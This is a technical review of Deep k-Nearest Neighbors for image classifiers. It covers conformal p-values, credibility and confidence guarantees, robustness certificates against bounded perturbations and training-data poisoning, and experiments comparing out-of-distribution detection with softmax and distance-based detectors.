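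A user may also want to test a whole batch of inputs at once, for example to check whether a camera has started to fail. Fisher's test combines many p-values into one, but it is valid only if they are independent. Conformal p-values aren't, because they all come from the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that when a large batch has three times as many inputs as the calibration set, a test designed to have a false alarm rate of 5 per cent has a rate of 20.5 per cent.

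### Detection and the chance of being right

These limits apply only to ordinary inputs and do not ensure low credibility for letters or adversarial examples. A program that ignored the image and drew its credibility at random between 0 and 1 would have the same false alarm limit, and at a threshold of 0.05 it would flag 5 per cent of the letters. DkNN could flag fewer if its network represented an A much like a 4. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that the output is never misleading, however badly the nonconformity score is chosen. That is fair for exchangeable inputs, but a letter with a credibility of 1 would mislead a user.

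The proof also does not show that confidence is the probability that a prediction is right, although Papernot and McDaniel describe it as an indication of how likely the prediction is to be correct according to the training set. For the earlier image whose neighbours split 7, 7 and 6, each label has a p-value of 0.10 with the correction, so confidence is still 0.90. These p-values add up to 0.3, so they cannot be the probabilities of the labels, which would have to add up to 1.

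A p-value measures how unusual a score would be if the label were right. The probability that the label is right, given the score, also depends on how common each class is and how often images of other classes get similar scores. The calibration count does not include that information.

Confidence has a weaker guarantee. If a prediction is wrong, the true label's p-value is no larger than the second-largest p-value, which is at most $\varepsilon$ when the confidence is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The probability that an ordinary input gets a wrong prediction with confidence that high is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. This is a share of all ordinary inputs, including those with lower confidence. Out of 1,000 inputs, up to 100 on average may get a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.9 or more. If only 500 predictions have confidence that high, as many as a fifth of them could be wrong.

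Credibility isn't the probability of being right either. Papernot and McDaniel compare it with an ideal in which, for example, predictions with a credibility of 0.8 are right about 80 per cent of the time. Without ties, the p-values of true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their mean is about 0.5. If a classifier is 99 per cent accurate, its credibility is nearly always the p-value of the true label, so its mean credibility is also about 0.5. Ties can raise the mean, but the rank argument doesn't imply that it will match the accuracy.

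### Classes and individual inputs

The coverage guarantee holds on average over all ordinary inputs. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with an error rate of 5 per cent that errs for 10 per cent of men and for no women. Similarly, if one traffic sign makes up 2 per cent of all images, the prediction sets could miss it every time and still have 95 per cent coverage overall.

Class-wise calibration, the option in scio that compares each label only with calibration examples of its own class, prevents this. If $m_j$ calibration examples have the label $j$, the p-value becomes

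$$p_j(x)=\frac{1+|\{i: y_i=j,\ S_i\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{1+m_j}.$$

An image of a stop sign is exchangeable with the calibration images of stop signs, so the rank argument holds within that class. Vovk proves that the error rate is then at most $\varepsilon$ for every class. The limit on false alarms also holds for each class, because credibility is still at least the true label's p-value.

However, rare classes can make rejection impossible. A label's p-value is at least $1/(m_j+1)$, even if none of the neighbours have that label. A single class with ten calibration images therefore keeps every input's credibility at or above 1/11 (about 0.09), so a threshold of 0.05 would never reject anything. Every class needs at least 19 calibration images for that threshold, and at least 99 for a threshold of 0.01. Papernot and McDaniel had only about 20 per traffic sign on average, so any much rarer sign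 would prevent rejection at 0.05. A rare sign could even change the prediction. If the best-supported sign has a p-value of 0.05, a rare sign could be predicted with a p-value of 0.09 and no neighbours.

Someone who has to decide about a single image would prefer a guarantee that holds for each image separately, so that its prediction set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Vovk and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this for every possible data source and still give useful answers, unless individual inputs recur with positive probability.

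The proof takes any image $x$ and any label, such as 8, and changes the data source slightly so that it very occasionally produces $x$, always with the label 8. A data set of realistic size would almost never contain $x$, so data from the two sources would be indistinguishable and the method would treat $x$ the same way under both. Since $x$ always has the label 8 in the changed source, the method has to include 8 in the prediction set for $x$ with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The same reasoning applies to every other label, so with ten digits and an error level of 0.1, the sets would have to contain at least nine labels on average.

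Digital images have a finite number of possible pixel values, so the theorem need not apply to them. But using this exception would require a calibration set with many copies of the same image. A guarantee for each group of images, such as photographs taken by day and by night, is more practical. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that calibrating each group separately provides this guarantee if the user defines the groups without looking at the calibration data.

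### Ties and the choice of k

DkNN's nonconformity scores are whole numbers, so many are tied. In the worked example, one neighbour with a different label lowers the corrected credibility from 1 to 12/20 = 0.60, and no value in between is possible. The rank argument still holds with ties, but they can make the p-values of true labels larger than necessary.

The gap can be much wider for an accurate network. Suppose that for 742 of 750 calibration images, all 300 neighbours have the correct label. A new image with 299 neighbours of one label and one of another then has a credibility of at most 9/751, or about 0.012, although one differing neighbour out of 300 is little reason for suspicion. A threshold of 0.05 would reject every image whose neighbours do not all have the same label. The false alarm rate would be about 1 per cent, well below the permitted 5 per cent.

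Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage exceeds $1-\varepsilon$ by at most $1/(n+1)$ plus the probability that the new score equals some calibration score. For DkNN that probability can be close to 1, so this upper bound on coverage is of little use.

One remedy is to count only a random fraction of the tied examples. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) shows that random tie-breaking with class-wise p-values gives an error rate of exactly $\varepsilon$ in each class, in an idealised setting where the data distribution is known. In the worked example, an image with unanimous neighbours would get a random credibility between 0.55 and 1. Two runs on the same image could give different credibilities, which makes it harder to decide whether to trust a single prediction.

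The first step of the proof also requires the user to fix $k$ before calibration. If a grid search like Papernot and McDaniel's uses the calibration images to choose $k$, for instance by finding the value that gives them the lowest scores, a new image's score will tend to be higher than theirs because the new image had no influence on the choice. The false alarm rate can then exceed $\varepsilon$. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a similar example of picking whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration set.

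Choosing $k$ on the calibration images weakens the coverage guarantee only to a limited extent if there are few candidate values and many images. For independent draws and a fixed $k$, the probability that coverage falls more than $\Delta$ below $1-\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$. With ten candidate values, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is at most ten times that bound. With 750 images and an error level of 0.1, there is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance that all ten values have a coverage of at least 84 per cent, whichever one the search picks. Choosing $k$ on a separate set of images restores the full guarantee.

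### How much depends on the calibration set

The probability in the rank argument is taken over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new input. A user usually has only one calibration set and may keep it for years. Bates and colleagues imagine many researchers who each draw their own. The false alarm limit holds on average across them, but some will by chance draw a set that keeps their false alarm rate above the limit for as long as they use it.

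For independent draws without ties, the coverage that a particular calibration set gives follows a beta distribution with a mean of about $1-\varepsilon$ and a variance of about

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n+2}.$$

The standard deviations, in percentage points, are:

| Calibration examples | Error level 0.1 | Error level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 750 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
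| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With 750 calibration images and an error level of 0.1, about 95 per cent of calibration sets give a coverage between 88 and 92 per cent. Ties can only raise the coverage. The spread is a bigger concern when each class is calibrated separately, because a class may have only 20 calibration examples. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues make the same point about engineering models, where even a large data set can leave few calibration examples for each region of the input space. The average guarantee is then a poor guide to the coverage a user will get.

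A user can allow for bad luck by choosing a stricter threshold. Vovk shows that to keep the error rate at or below $E$ with probability $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, it is enough to use the error level

$$\varepsilon=E-\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\delta}{2n}}.$$

For 750 images, a maximum error rate of 10 per cent and a probability of 95 per cent, this gives a threshold of 0.055. Vovk's more exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 0.083. Both thresholds apply when the user chooses the error level in advance. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that are valid for all thresholds at once with a chosen probability, so a user can pick the threshold after seeing the scores. A test using these p-values sometimes detects fewer outliers.

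The original form of conformal prediction, which refits the model for each new input and candidate label, has no comparable guarantee for one particular data set. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which coverage drops to zero on a share of data sets close to $\varepsilon$. Amann (2025), in *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets*, proves that this risk disappears in large samples if the prediction sets are slightly enlarged, the scores are bounded in probability, and removing one example barely changes the scores. DkNN does not need such conditions, because its network and stored examples stay the same throughout calibration and testing.

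### Inputs from a different source

When the inputs in use differ systematically from the calibration examples, exchangeability fails and the false alarm limit is no longer guaranteed. Some specific kinds of change can still be handled. If only the class frequencies change, class-wise calibration is enough, because its false alarm limit holds for each class separately and therefore for any mixture of them.

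Another case is covariate shift, in which some kinds of image become more common but the probability of each label for a given image stays the same. Suppose the user knows the ratio $w(x)$ between the probability of image $x$ in use and its probability in the calibration source. Weighted conformal prediction replaces each count with a sum of these ratios:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,S_i\ge\alpha(x,j)}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)}.$$

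The proof uses the rank argument with unequal probabilities. Given the $n+1$ examples but not their order, the probability that a particular example is the new input is proportional to its ratio.

Suppose half of the images in the calibration source are dark, but three quarters of the images the classifier is used on are. Dark images then have a weight of 1.5 and bright ones 0.5. In the worked example, if the new image and ten of the 19 calibration images are dark, the weights add up to 21. Two calibration images score at least as high as the new one with the label 5. The label's p-value is (1.5 + 3)/21 ≈ 0.21 if both are dark and (1.5 + 1)/21 ≈ 0.12 if both are bright, compared with 0.15 without weights.

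The user has to estimate the ratios, which is hard for images, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. Weighting also does not help to detect letters among digits. Letters never occur in the calibration source, so their ratio is not finite, and as the new input's weight grows, the p-value of every label approaches 1. Weighting prevents false alarms on legitimate inputs under new conditions, but it also makes the method accept more unfamiliar inputs.

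### Bounded changes to an input

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so no ratio of probabilities describes them. A limit on the size of the change can still lead to a guarantee. Suppose the attacker starts from an ordinary image $x$ and submits an altered image $\tilde x$ at a distance of at most $r$. The user could compute the lowest nonconformity score of any image within that distance of $\tilde x$:

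$$\alpha_{\min}(\tilde x,j)=\min_{\lVert x'-\tilde x\rVert\le r}\alpha(x',j).$$

The minimum is taken over a set of images that includes the original, so this score is at most $\alpha(x,j)$. The p-value for label $j$ is therefore at least as high as it would have been for the original image. Even if someone has altered every image, coverage is still at least $1-\varepsilon$, and a user who rejects based on the largest of these p-values has a false alarm rate of at most $\varepsilon$.

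This protects the true label but does not expose the attack. Wrong labels also get the lower scores, so a forged label may look better supported than before. Guaranteeing detection requires a bound in the other direction, showing that every wrong label's nonconformity score stays high for all images within $r$ of the original, so that no wrong label can reach the credibility needed for acceptance.

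Finding the exact minimum is usually infeasible, but a lower bound on it is enough. One way to get one is to prove a limit on how far the input's representation can move at each layer. If it moves by at most $\delta$, its Euclidean distance to any training example also changes by at most $\delta$. A neighbour at distance $d$ therefore stays among the $k$ nearest if fewer than $k$ other training examples lie within distance $d+2\delta$.

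For example, let $k$ be 5, with the nearest neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 and the next example at 2.0. If $\delta$ is 0.2, all five are certain to stay, but if it is 0.4, only the closest two are. The same test works for cosine similarity if the program first scales all representations to length 1. However, bounds on the movement tend to grow from layer to layer, and in a deep network they may become too loose to guarantee that any neighbour stays.

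Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on individual layers. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image and averages their scores. Dividing DkNN's score by $lk$, its maximum, gives a number between 0 and 1. Let $g(x)$ be the average of this number over the noise, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For any image $x'$ within a Euclidean distance $r$ of $x$,

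$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(g(x))-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\le g(x')\le\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(g(x))+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

If on average 30 of an image's 300 neighbours have a label other than the candidate, $g(x)$ is 0.1. Changing the image by as much as the noise level ($r=\sigma$) can lower that average to about 3 or raise it to about 117, which is a wide range. The calculation also requires a neighbour search at every layer for each noisy copy, and the calibration images have to be scored the same way. The user also has to allow for the error of estimating an average from a finite number of copies.

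A user could add any of these techniques to DkNN, since they only require a score for each input and label. Papernot and McDaniel's published algorithm has no weights for a changed source and no bounds for altered images, so the conformal guarantee does not cover its scores in either case.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also tamper with the training examples, for instance by inserting some with wrong labels, which is known as poisoning. The false alarm limit still holds if the calibration set is clean and the user computes its scores after the tampering, because the rank argument applies to any network and any stored examples, including corrupt ones. However, the attacker can change the support for a wrong label on a chosen input.

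This change has a simple bound if the attacker inserts points only into the store of neighbours and the network stays frozen. At each layer, $t$ new points can replace at most $t$ of the $k$ nearest neighbours, so the nonconformity score changes by at most $t$ per layer, or $lt$ in total. With four layers and $k=75$, ten inserted points can change the score by at most 40 out of 300. The change reaches 40 only if every inserted point is among the $k$ nearest neighbours at all four layers.

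The calibration scores can move just as much, possibly in the opposite direction. A calibration score can therefore go from 80 below the new input's score to level with it. After ten insertions, the p-value of label $j$ can be no higher than

$$\frac{1+|\{i: S_i\ge \alpha(x,j)-80\}|}{n+1},$$

where all scores are those from before the attack. Suppose none of an image's 300 neighbours have the attacker's label, and only five of 750 calibration images score 220 or more. The label's p-value then stays at or below 6/751, or 0.008, whatever the ten points are. This would be a certificate that the attack cannot make the label credible.

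The bound gives no protection in the small worked example. With $k=5$, one inserted point can shift every score by 4 out of 20, and the p-value of label 5 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1. A larger $k$ makes each inserted point less influential, provided the additional neighbours also support the correct label.

The predicted label has a similar certificate. At each layer, an inserted point can move at most one vote from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. With four layers, ten inserted points therefore cannot change the label if it leads by more than 80 votes, and 37 cannot change it if all 300 votes agree.

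These certificates fail if the network trains on the inserted examples, because the weights and all the representations can change. A user could cover that case by splitting the training data into 100 parts, with a fixed rule that assigns each example without reference to the others. They would then train a separate network on each part, with fixed random seeds, and average the 100 nonconformity scores. Ten inserted examples could affect at most ten networks, so the average could move by at most a tenth of its range, or 30 out of 300. But each network would learn from only a hundredth of the data, which would probably make its representations much worse.

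Tampering with the calibration set has a smaller effect. Each altered example changes the count in a p-value by at most 1, so ten altered examples out of 750 move any p-value by at most 10/751, or about 1.3 percentage points.

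## Experiments on clean, mislabelled and out-of-distribution images

The conformal guarantee limits how often DkNN rejects ordinary inputs, but only experiments can show whether wrong predictions and unfamiliar images get low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel could not check credibility scores directly, because a data set gives the correct label of each image but not how much support a prediction deserves. They tested the scores indirectly on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB by checking whether predictions with higher credibility were more often right and whether credibility dropped on images unlike the training data.

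### Reliability diagrams on ordinary test images

A reliability diagram groups test images by score and plots the share of correct predictions in each group. If the score were a calibrated probability, about 75 per cent of the predictions with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 would be right, and the diagram would follow a diagonal line. Papernot and McDaniel drew these diagrams for the softmax probability and for credibility, and they acknowledge that the softmax diagrams look closer to the diagonal. In DkNN's favour, they point out that the softmax probability was above 0.8 for almost every test image, while credibility was spread over much more of its range on a hard data set like SVHN.

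The rank argument implies a wide spread for any nonconformity score without ties, so the spread is not a merit in itself. It also keeps an accurate classifier off the diagonal, where accuracy equals credibility. Suppose DkNN classifies 1,000 digits and gets 991 right, as its accuracy on MNIST implies. Without ties, the true label has a p-value below 0.1 for about 100 of them. At most nine of these 100 can be mistakes, so at least 91 are correct predictions with a credibility below 0.1. The accuracy in the lowest group is therefore at least 91 per cent, while the diagonal would put it at 5 per cent. Ties leave fewer images in that group and can lower its accuracy, but there is no reason to expect it to match the diagonal.

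For the same reason, mean credibility need not match accuracy. *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) reports both. It proposes a successor to DkNN that applies statistical tests to the distances of neighbours, and includes the original method for comparison. It also adds FashionMNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of clothing, to the datasets tested.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Mean softmax probability | DkNN accuracy | Mean credibility |
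|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8% | 0.990 | 98.8% | 0.663 |
| FashionMNIST | 90.5% | 0.977 | 89.7% | 0.552 |
| SVHN | 90.2% | 0.921 | 90.4% | 0.451 |
| GTSRB | 92.8% | 0.958 | 93.0% | 0.460 |

The average softmax probability exceeds the accuracy by about seven points on FashionMNIST and by less on the other data sets. Credibility is more than 30 points below the accuracy on every data set.

Credibility could still help catch mistakes if wrong predictions tend to get lower values than right ones. Dziedzic and colleagues set separate thresholds for softmax and DkNN so that both accepted nearly the same share of ordinary test images, then measured accuracy on the accepted ones. On MNIST, where both accepted 95.6 per cent, accuracy rose to 99.8 per cent with softmax and 99.6 per cent with DkNN. With about 90 per cent accepted, softmax and DkNN reached 94.5 and 93.6 per cent on FashionMNIST,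 and 94.9 and 95.1 per cent on SVHN. Both scores remove a good share of the mistakes, and neither is clearly better on these three data sets.

DkNN appears to do far better than softmax on traffic signs, with 97.9 per cent accuracy against 92.8, but the softmax figure may be a misprint. It is the same as the network's accuracy on the whole GTSRB test set. If it is correct, discarding the tenth of the images with the lowest softmax probabilities removed the same proportion of right and wrong predictions, which would be very unusual.

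*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compared other scores on medical images. It found that scores from a network's output layer were typically better at detecting the network's errors and scores from its internal features at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so a user might want one of each.

### Mislabelled test images

Papernot and McDaniel also looked for errors in the data by searching the test sets for images that DkNN, with high credibility, labelled differently from the dataset. They found an MNIST image of a 4 with the recorded label 9 and an SVHN image of a 5 with the label 1. Other images were ambiguous, including a digit that was probably a 5 until its writer corrected it to a 0. In two SVHN photographs, the recorded label matched a digit cut off at the left edge instead of the one in the centre.

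These examples show that DkNN can disagree with the recorded label because the label is wrong. Each such image counts as a mistake in the reliability diagrams, so DkNN's accuracy at high credibility is probably a little higher than the diagrams suggest.

It is harder to say how well the search works. Papernot and McDaniel show only some of the images it returned, and they do not say how many it returned or how many of those were correctly labelled. They also did not try the same search with the softmax probability, which might have found many of the same images. They found no mislabelled traffic signs, but we can't tell whether the search missed any without knowing how many GTSRB contains. The search could also miss an error that is common in the training set, because the neighbours would then have the same wrong label.

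*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) also uses nearest neighbours, to calculate a "suspicion score" for each label in a data set. The method represents every image by the 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of a pretrained network, finds the ten nearest images by cosine distance, and gives closer ones more weight. A label's score is higher when less of the total weight belongs to images with the same label. The method uses a single layer and no calibration set, then rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.9 has no fixed meaning outside the data set it came from.

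### The basketball photograph

One experiment used the neighbours to interpret a prediction, without using credibility. Stock and Cissé had shown that a ResNet, a common type of image network, labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium as "basketball", and they presented this as an example of bias related to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel ran the photograph through a ResNet trained on ImageNet and used the last hidden layer to find its ten nearest training images within the predicted class. These showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air that resembled the football in colour and position.

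They then cropped the football out of the photograph, and the prediction changed to "racket". The ten nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white on a green lawn, with a hand in the air like Obama. Papernot and McDaniel conjecture that the ball contributed to the first prediction, and add that this does not rule out the bias Stock and Cissé reported.

The crop is better evidence for this than the neighbours are. Cropping changed the label without changing the man's skin colour, so skin colour alone was not enough to produce "basketball" in this photograph. However, cropping also altered the framing and the background. Seven of the ten neighbours were black, but this means little unless we know how many of the players in ImageNet's basketball pictures are black. The search also covered only the predicted class, so the neighbours could not show support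 for another label. The case illustrates how a developer might form an explanation and test it, but it is a single photograph, chosen because its label was already known to be wrong.

### Mean scores on unfamiliar images

For the second test, Papernot and McDaniel used two kinds of image that each network had not learned to classify. They tested the MNIST network on NotMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J in computer fonts, and the SVHN network on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles. They also tested each network on digits from its own test set, rotated by 45 degrees. Dziedzic and colleagues later repeated all four tests and also reported the mean scores on ordinary images.

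| Network and images | Mean credibility, 2018 | Mean softmax, 2018 | Mean credibility, 2022 | Mean softmax, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ordinary digits | not given | not given | 66% | 99% |
| MNIST: NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% | 6% | 94% |
| MNIST: rotated digits | 9% | 31% | 17% | 84% |
| SVHN: ordinary digits | not given | not given | 45% | 92% |
| SVHN: CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% | 9% | 69% |
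| SVHN: rotated digits | 18% | 33% | 6% | 69% |

Papernot and McDaniel conclude from the 2018 figures that credibility is better calibrated than the softmax probability on such inputs. They write in their introduction that credibility is below 10 per cent on these inputs, which is true of the MNIST network but not of the SVHN network.

The two scores have different ranges, so the lower mean does not show that credibility is the better detector. With ten classes, the largest softmax probability cannot be below 10 per cent, while credibility can be 0. Credibility is also much lower on ordinary images, with a mean of roughly 45 per cent on house numbers, compared with roughly 92 per cent for the softmax probability. Each score's mean on CIFAR-10, 15 per cent for credibility and 52 per cent for softmax, has to be compared with that score's own mean on house numbers.

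Lowering the softmax mean does not necessarily improve detection. For example, raising every softmax probability to the tenth power turns 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.9 into 0.35. Unfamiliar images would then have much lower scores, but the order of the images would stay the same, so a user who adjusted the threshold accordingly would reject the same ones.

The softmax figures also differ greatly between the two papers. The mean for letters was 33 per cent in 2018 and 94 per cent in 2022, although Dziedzic and colleagues say they used the same network architecture. They do not comment on the difference, which may come from training details or an error in one of the papers. It makes a softmax mean from any single network a poor baseline. Mean credibility for the letters was 6 per cent in both papers.

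### Unfamiliar images at equal acceptance of ordinary ones

A fairer way to compare the methods is to fix the share of ordinary images that each one accepts, then count how many unfamiliar images it also accepts. Dziedzic and colleagues did this using their thresholds for ordinary images. The table gives the percentage of images that each method accepted.

| Network and images | Softmax | DkNN | p-DkNN |
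|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST: ordinary** | 95.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| NotMNIST | 20.0 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 6.8 | 30.0 | 17.0 |
| Rotated | 39.9 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| **FashionMNIST: ordinary** | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| NotMNIST | 77.4 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| MNIST | 74.8 | 44.1 | 16.1 |
| Rotated | 67.5 | 25.1 | 30.7 |
| **SVHN: ordinary** | 90.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 32.2 | 37.5 |
| GTSRB | 54.5 | 33.0 | 36.2 |
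| Rotated | 53.5 | 16.5 | 27.3 |
| **GTSRB: ordinary** | 90.0 | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.9 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| SVHN | 21.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Rotated | 55.6 | 57.2 | 50.2 |

DkNN accepted fewer unfamiliar images than the softmax threshold in all six tests of the FashionMNIST and SVHN networks, often by a wide margin, but more in all six tests of the MNIST and GTSRB networks. The worst case was images of clothing shown to the MNIST network, where DkNN accepted 30.0 per cent and the softmax threshold 6.8 per cent.

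Mean scores can be misleading, as the results on letters show. In the same paper, mean credibility fell from 66 per cent on digits to 6 per cent on letters, while mean softmax probability fell only from 99 to 94 per cent, yet the softmax threshold rejected more letters. Nearly all digits had a softmax probability above 0.974, so the threshold could be set there, above the mean for letters. DkNN's threshold had to be 0.05 to keep 95.6 per cent of the digits, and nearly a quarter of the letters had a credibility above that.

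Accepting a rotated image can be correct, since a tilted 7 is still a 7. DkNN gave the right label to 78.8 per cent of the rotated MNIST digits it accepted, so it accepted only about 9 per cent of all rotated digits with a wrong label, compared with about 7 per cent for the softmax threshold. On the other three data sets, both methods mislabelled most of the rotated images they accepted.

The results have no error bars, and each comparison uses only one threshold. A different network or a stricter threshold could narrow or reverse some of the gaps. Neither paper tested why DkNN did better on some data sets than on others.

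Under the false alarm limit, a credibility threshold of 0.04 should reject at most about 4 per cent of ordinary images, but on GTSRB it rejected 10 per cent. On SVHN, a threshold of 0.08 rejected 10.8 per cent. MNIST and FashionMNIST stayed within the limit. With a calibration set as large as the one from 2018, an unlucky draw could hardly explain the GTSRB result. The mean credibility of ordinary images should also be at least about 0.5, but it was 0.45 on SVHN and 0.46 on GTSRB. These results would be expected if the calibration images were more like the training images than the test images were, which would violate exchangeability. It would be wise to measure the false alarm rate on separate labelled images before relying on a threshold.

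Together, the two papers support the claim that credibility usually drops sharply on unfamiliar images. Dziedzic and colleagues report one exception, a mean of 0.552 for MNIST digits shown to the FashionMNIST network, but this is identical to the figure for ordinary clothing and looks like a copying error. A very low score is therefore a good reason to check an image. A score above the threshold is much weaker evidence that the image is familiar, since between 16 and 57 per cent of the unfamiliar images also scored above it. The papers do not support a general preference for DkNN over a softmax threshold. Papernot is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.

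### Larger images and newer networks

A separate group tested DkNN as a baseline for its own detector in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020). It used three pairs of datasets: MNIST with NotMNIST, CIFAR-10 with SVHN, and CIFAR-10 with objects from CIFAR-100, a related set with different classes. The last pair is the hardest and most realistic, because the unfamiliar images are the same kind of photograph and differ only in what they show. The group measured detection at false alarm rates below 5 per cent, and average precision, which is high when unfamiliar images come first in a ranking from most to least suspicious. The new detector, which also uses counts of neighbours' labels, beat DkNN on all three pairs. The comparison did not include a softmax threshold, so it does not help explain the mixed results of 2022.

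Dziedzic and colleagues ran similar tests with ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. DkNN did slightly better than p-DkNN, and the two did equally well for a network trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. DkNN can evidently work with a deeper network, though these images are only 32 pixels square.

*Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) changed the training instead, so that hidden layers mix examples of different classes more. It plotted the last layer's scores for SVHN and CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions. The two sets lay close together after ordinary training, but the CIFAR-10 images formed a separate cluster after the new training. This is encouraging, but the plot does not show what share of unfamiliar images a credibility threshold would catch.

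Tests on larger images are scarce. One likely reason is the computation needed to search every layer, which *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* calls prohibitive. *Layer Embedding Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Probability Calibration* describes DkNN as inapplicable to very large training sets when each image patch needs a separate search at every layer.

*DANCE* reports one of the few results on ImageNet, using 10,000 test photographs and 1,000 classes. The prediction sets of its "Deep k-NN" baseline contained the true label 95.3 per cent of the time and had 11.5 labels on average, far fewer than the 1,000 possible. But all the photographs came from classes the model was meant to recognise, and few experiments have tested how many unfamiliar photographs of that size would pass a credibility threshold.

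## Neighbour labels compared with neighbour distances in anomaly detection

DkNN uses distances to find an input's nearest training examples, then scores the prediction using only their labels. An image far from all the training data can therefore get a credibility of 1 if its neighbours share a label. Distance-based anomaly detectors use the distances instead of the labels. They only have to decide whether an input resembles the training data, and don't predict its class.

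### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The usual nearest-neighbour detector comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022). It uses only the last hidden layer of a trained network and handles a new input $x$ in three steps.

1. It divides the input's representation $\phi(x)$ by its length to get $z=\phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$. The stored training examples have gone through the same normalisation.
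2. It computes the Euclidean distances from $z$ to the stored examples. The $k$-th smallest of these distances is the score, $r_k$.
3. It rejects the input if $r_k$ exceeds a threshold. The user chooses the threshold so that a set share of ordinary inputs, typically 95 per cent, falls below it. No unfamiliar examples are necessary.

For two representations $a$ and $b$ of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is $2-2\cos(a,b)$, so the closest examples by distance are also the closest by cosine similarity. DkNN would find the same neighbours at this layer, given the same $k$ and stored examples.

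Normalisation matters because a network often gives ordinary images longer representations than unfamiliar ones, and long representations can be far apart even when the angle between them is small. For example, if an ordinary image and its neighbour both have representations of length 10, at an angle of 20 degrees, they are about 3.5 apart. An unfamiliar image and its neighbour, both of length 2 and at an angle of 60 degrees, are only 2 apart, so the unfamiliar image seems to fit better. After normalisation, the distances are 0.35 and 1. In a test on ImageNet, normalisation lowered the miss rate by 61 percentage points. This rate, usually called FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold which accepts 95 per cent of ordinary ones.

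The score also gives an estimate of how densely the training data fill the region around an input. If $k$ of $n$ examples lie within $r_k$ of $z$, on a sphere in $m$ dimensions, the density there is roughly

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{n\,c\,r_k^{\,m-1}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Sun and colleagues use this estimate to show that a threshold on $r_k$ is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that the input is ordinary. Their proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions. It does not cover a letter A that a digit network represents in the middle of its 4s.

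The main alternative in 2022 was Mahalanobis distance, which needs no stored examples. It fits a mean $\mu_j$ for each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, then scores an input by

$$\min_j\,(\phi(x)-\mu_j)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_j).$$

This is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of the usual spread in each direction. Sun and colleagues reported these average miss rates, in per cent:

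| Training and detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax probability | 57.7 | 67.0 |
| Ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance | 37.9 | 87.4 |
| Ordinary training, $r_k$ | 29.2 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive training, Mahalanobis distance | 16.5 | 63.2 |
| Contrastive training, $r_k$ | 11.1 | 38.5 |

Contrastive training pulls the representations of each class together, which helped both kinds of distance.

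With ordinary training on ImageNet, the average lead of $r_k$ over the softmax probability came entirely from one kind of unfamiliar image, close-up photographs of textures. On these, $r_k$ missed 10.9 per cent and the softmax probability missed 68.0 per cent. On the other three collections, which contain plants, animals and scenes, the mean miss rate was 68.9 per cent for $r_k$ and 66.6 per cent for the softmax probability.

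When the detector used a random 1 per cent of the training images and a $k$ of 10 instead of 1,000, its miss rate after contrastive training rose only from 38.5 to 39.2 per cent. The search then added no measurable time to the network's 7 milliseconds per image. The user still has to keep an index of stored examples and update it when the reference data change, which *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes as a practical limitation.

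### When the two scores disagree

An input's neighbours can be near or far, and they can agree or disagree about the label. The two scores raise an alarm in different cases:

| | Neighbours share a label | Neighbours have mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours are near** | Neither | DkNN only |
| **Neighbours are far** | $r_k$ only | Both |

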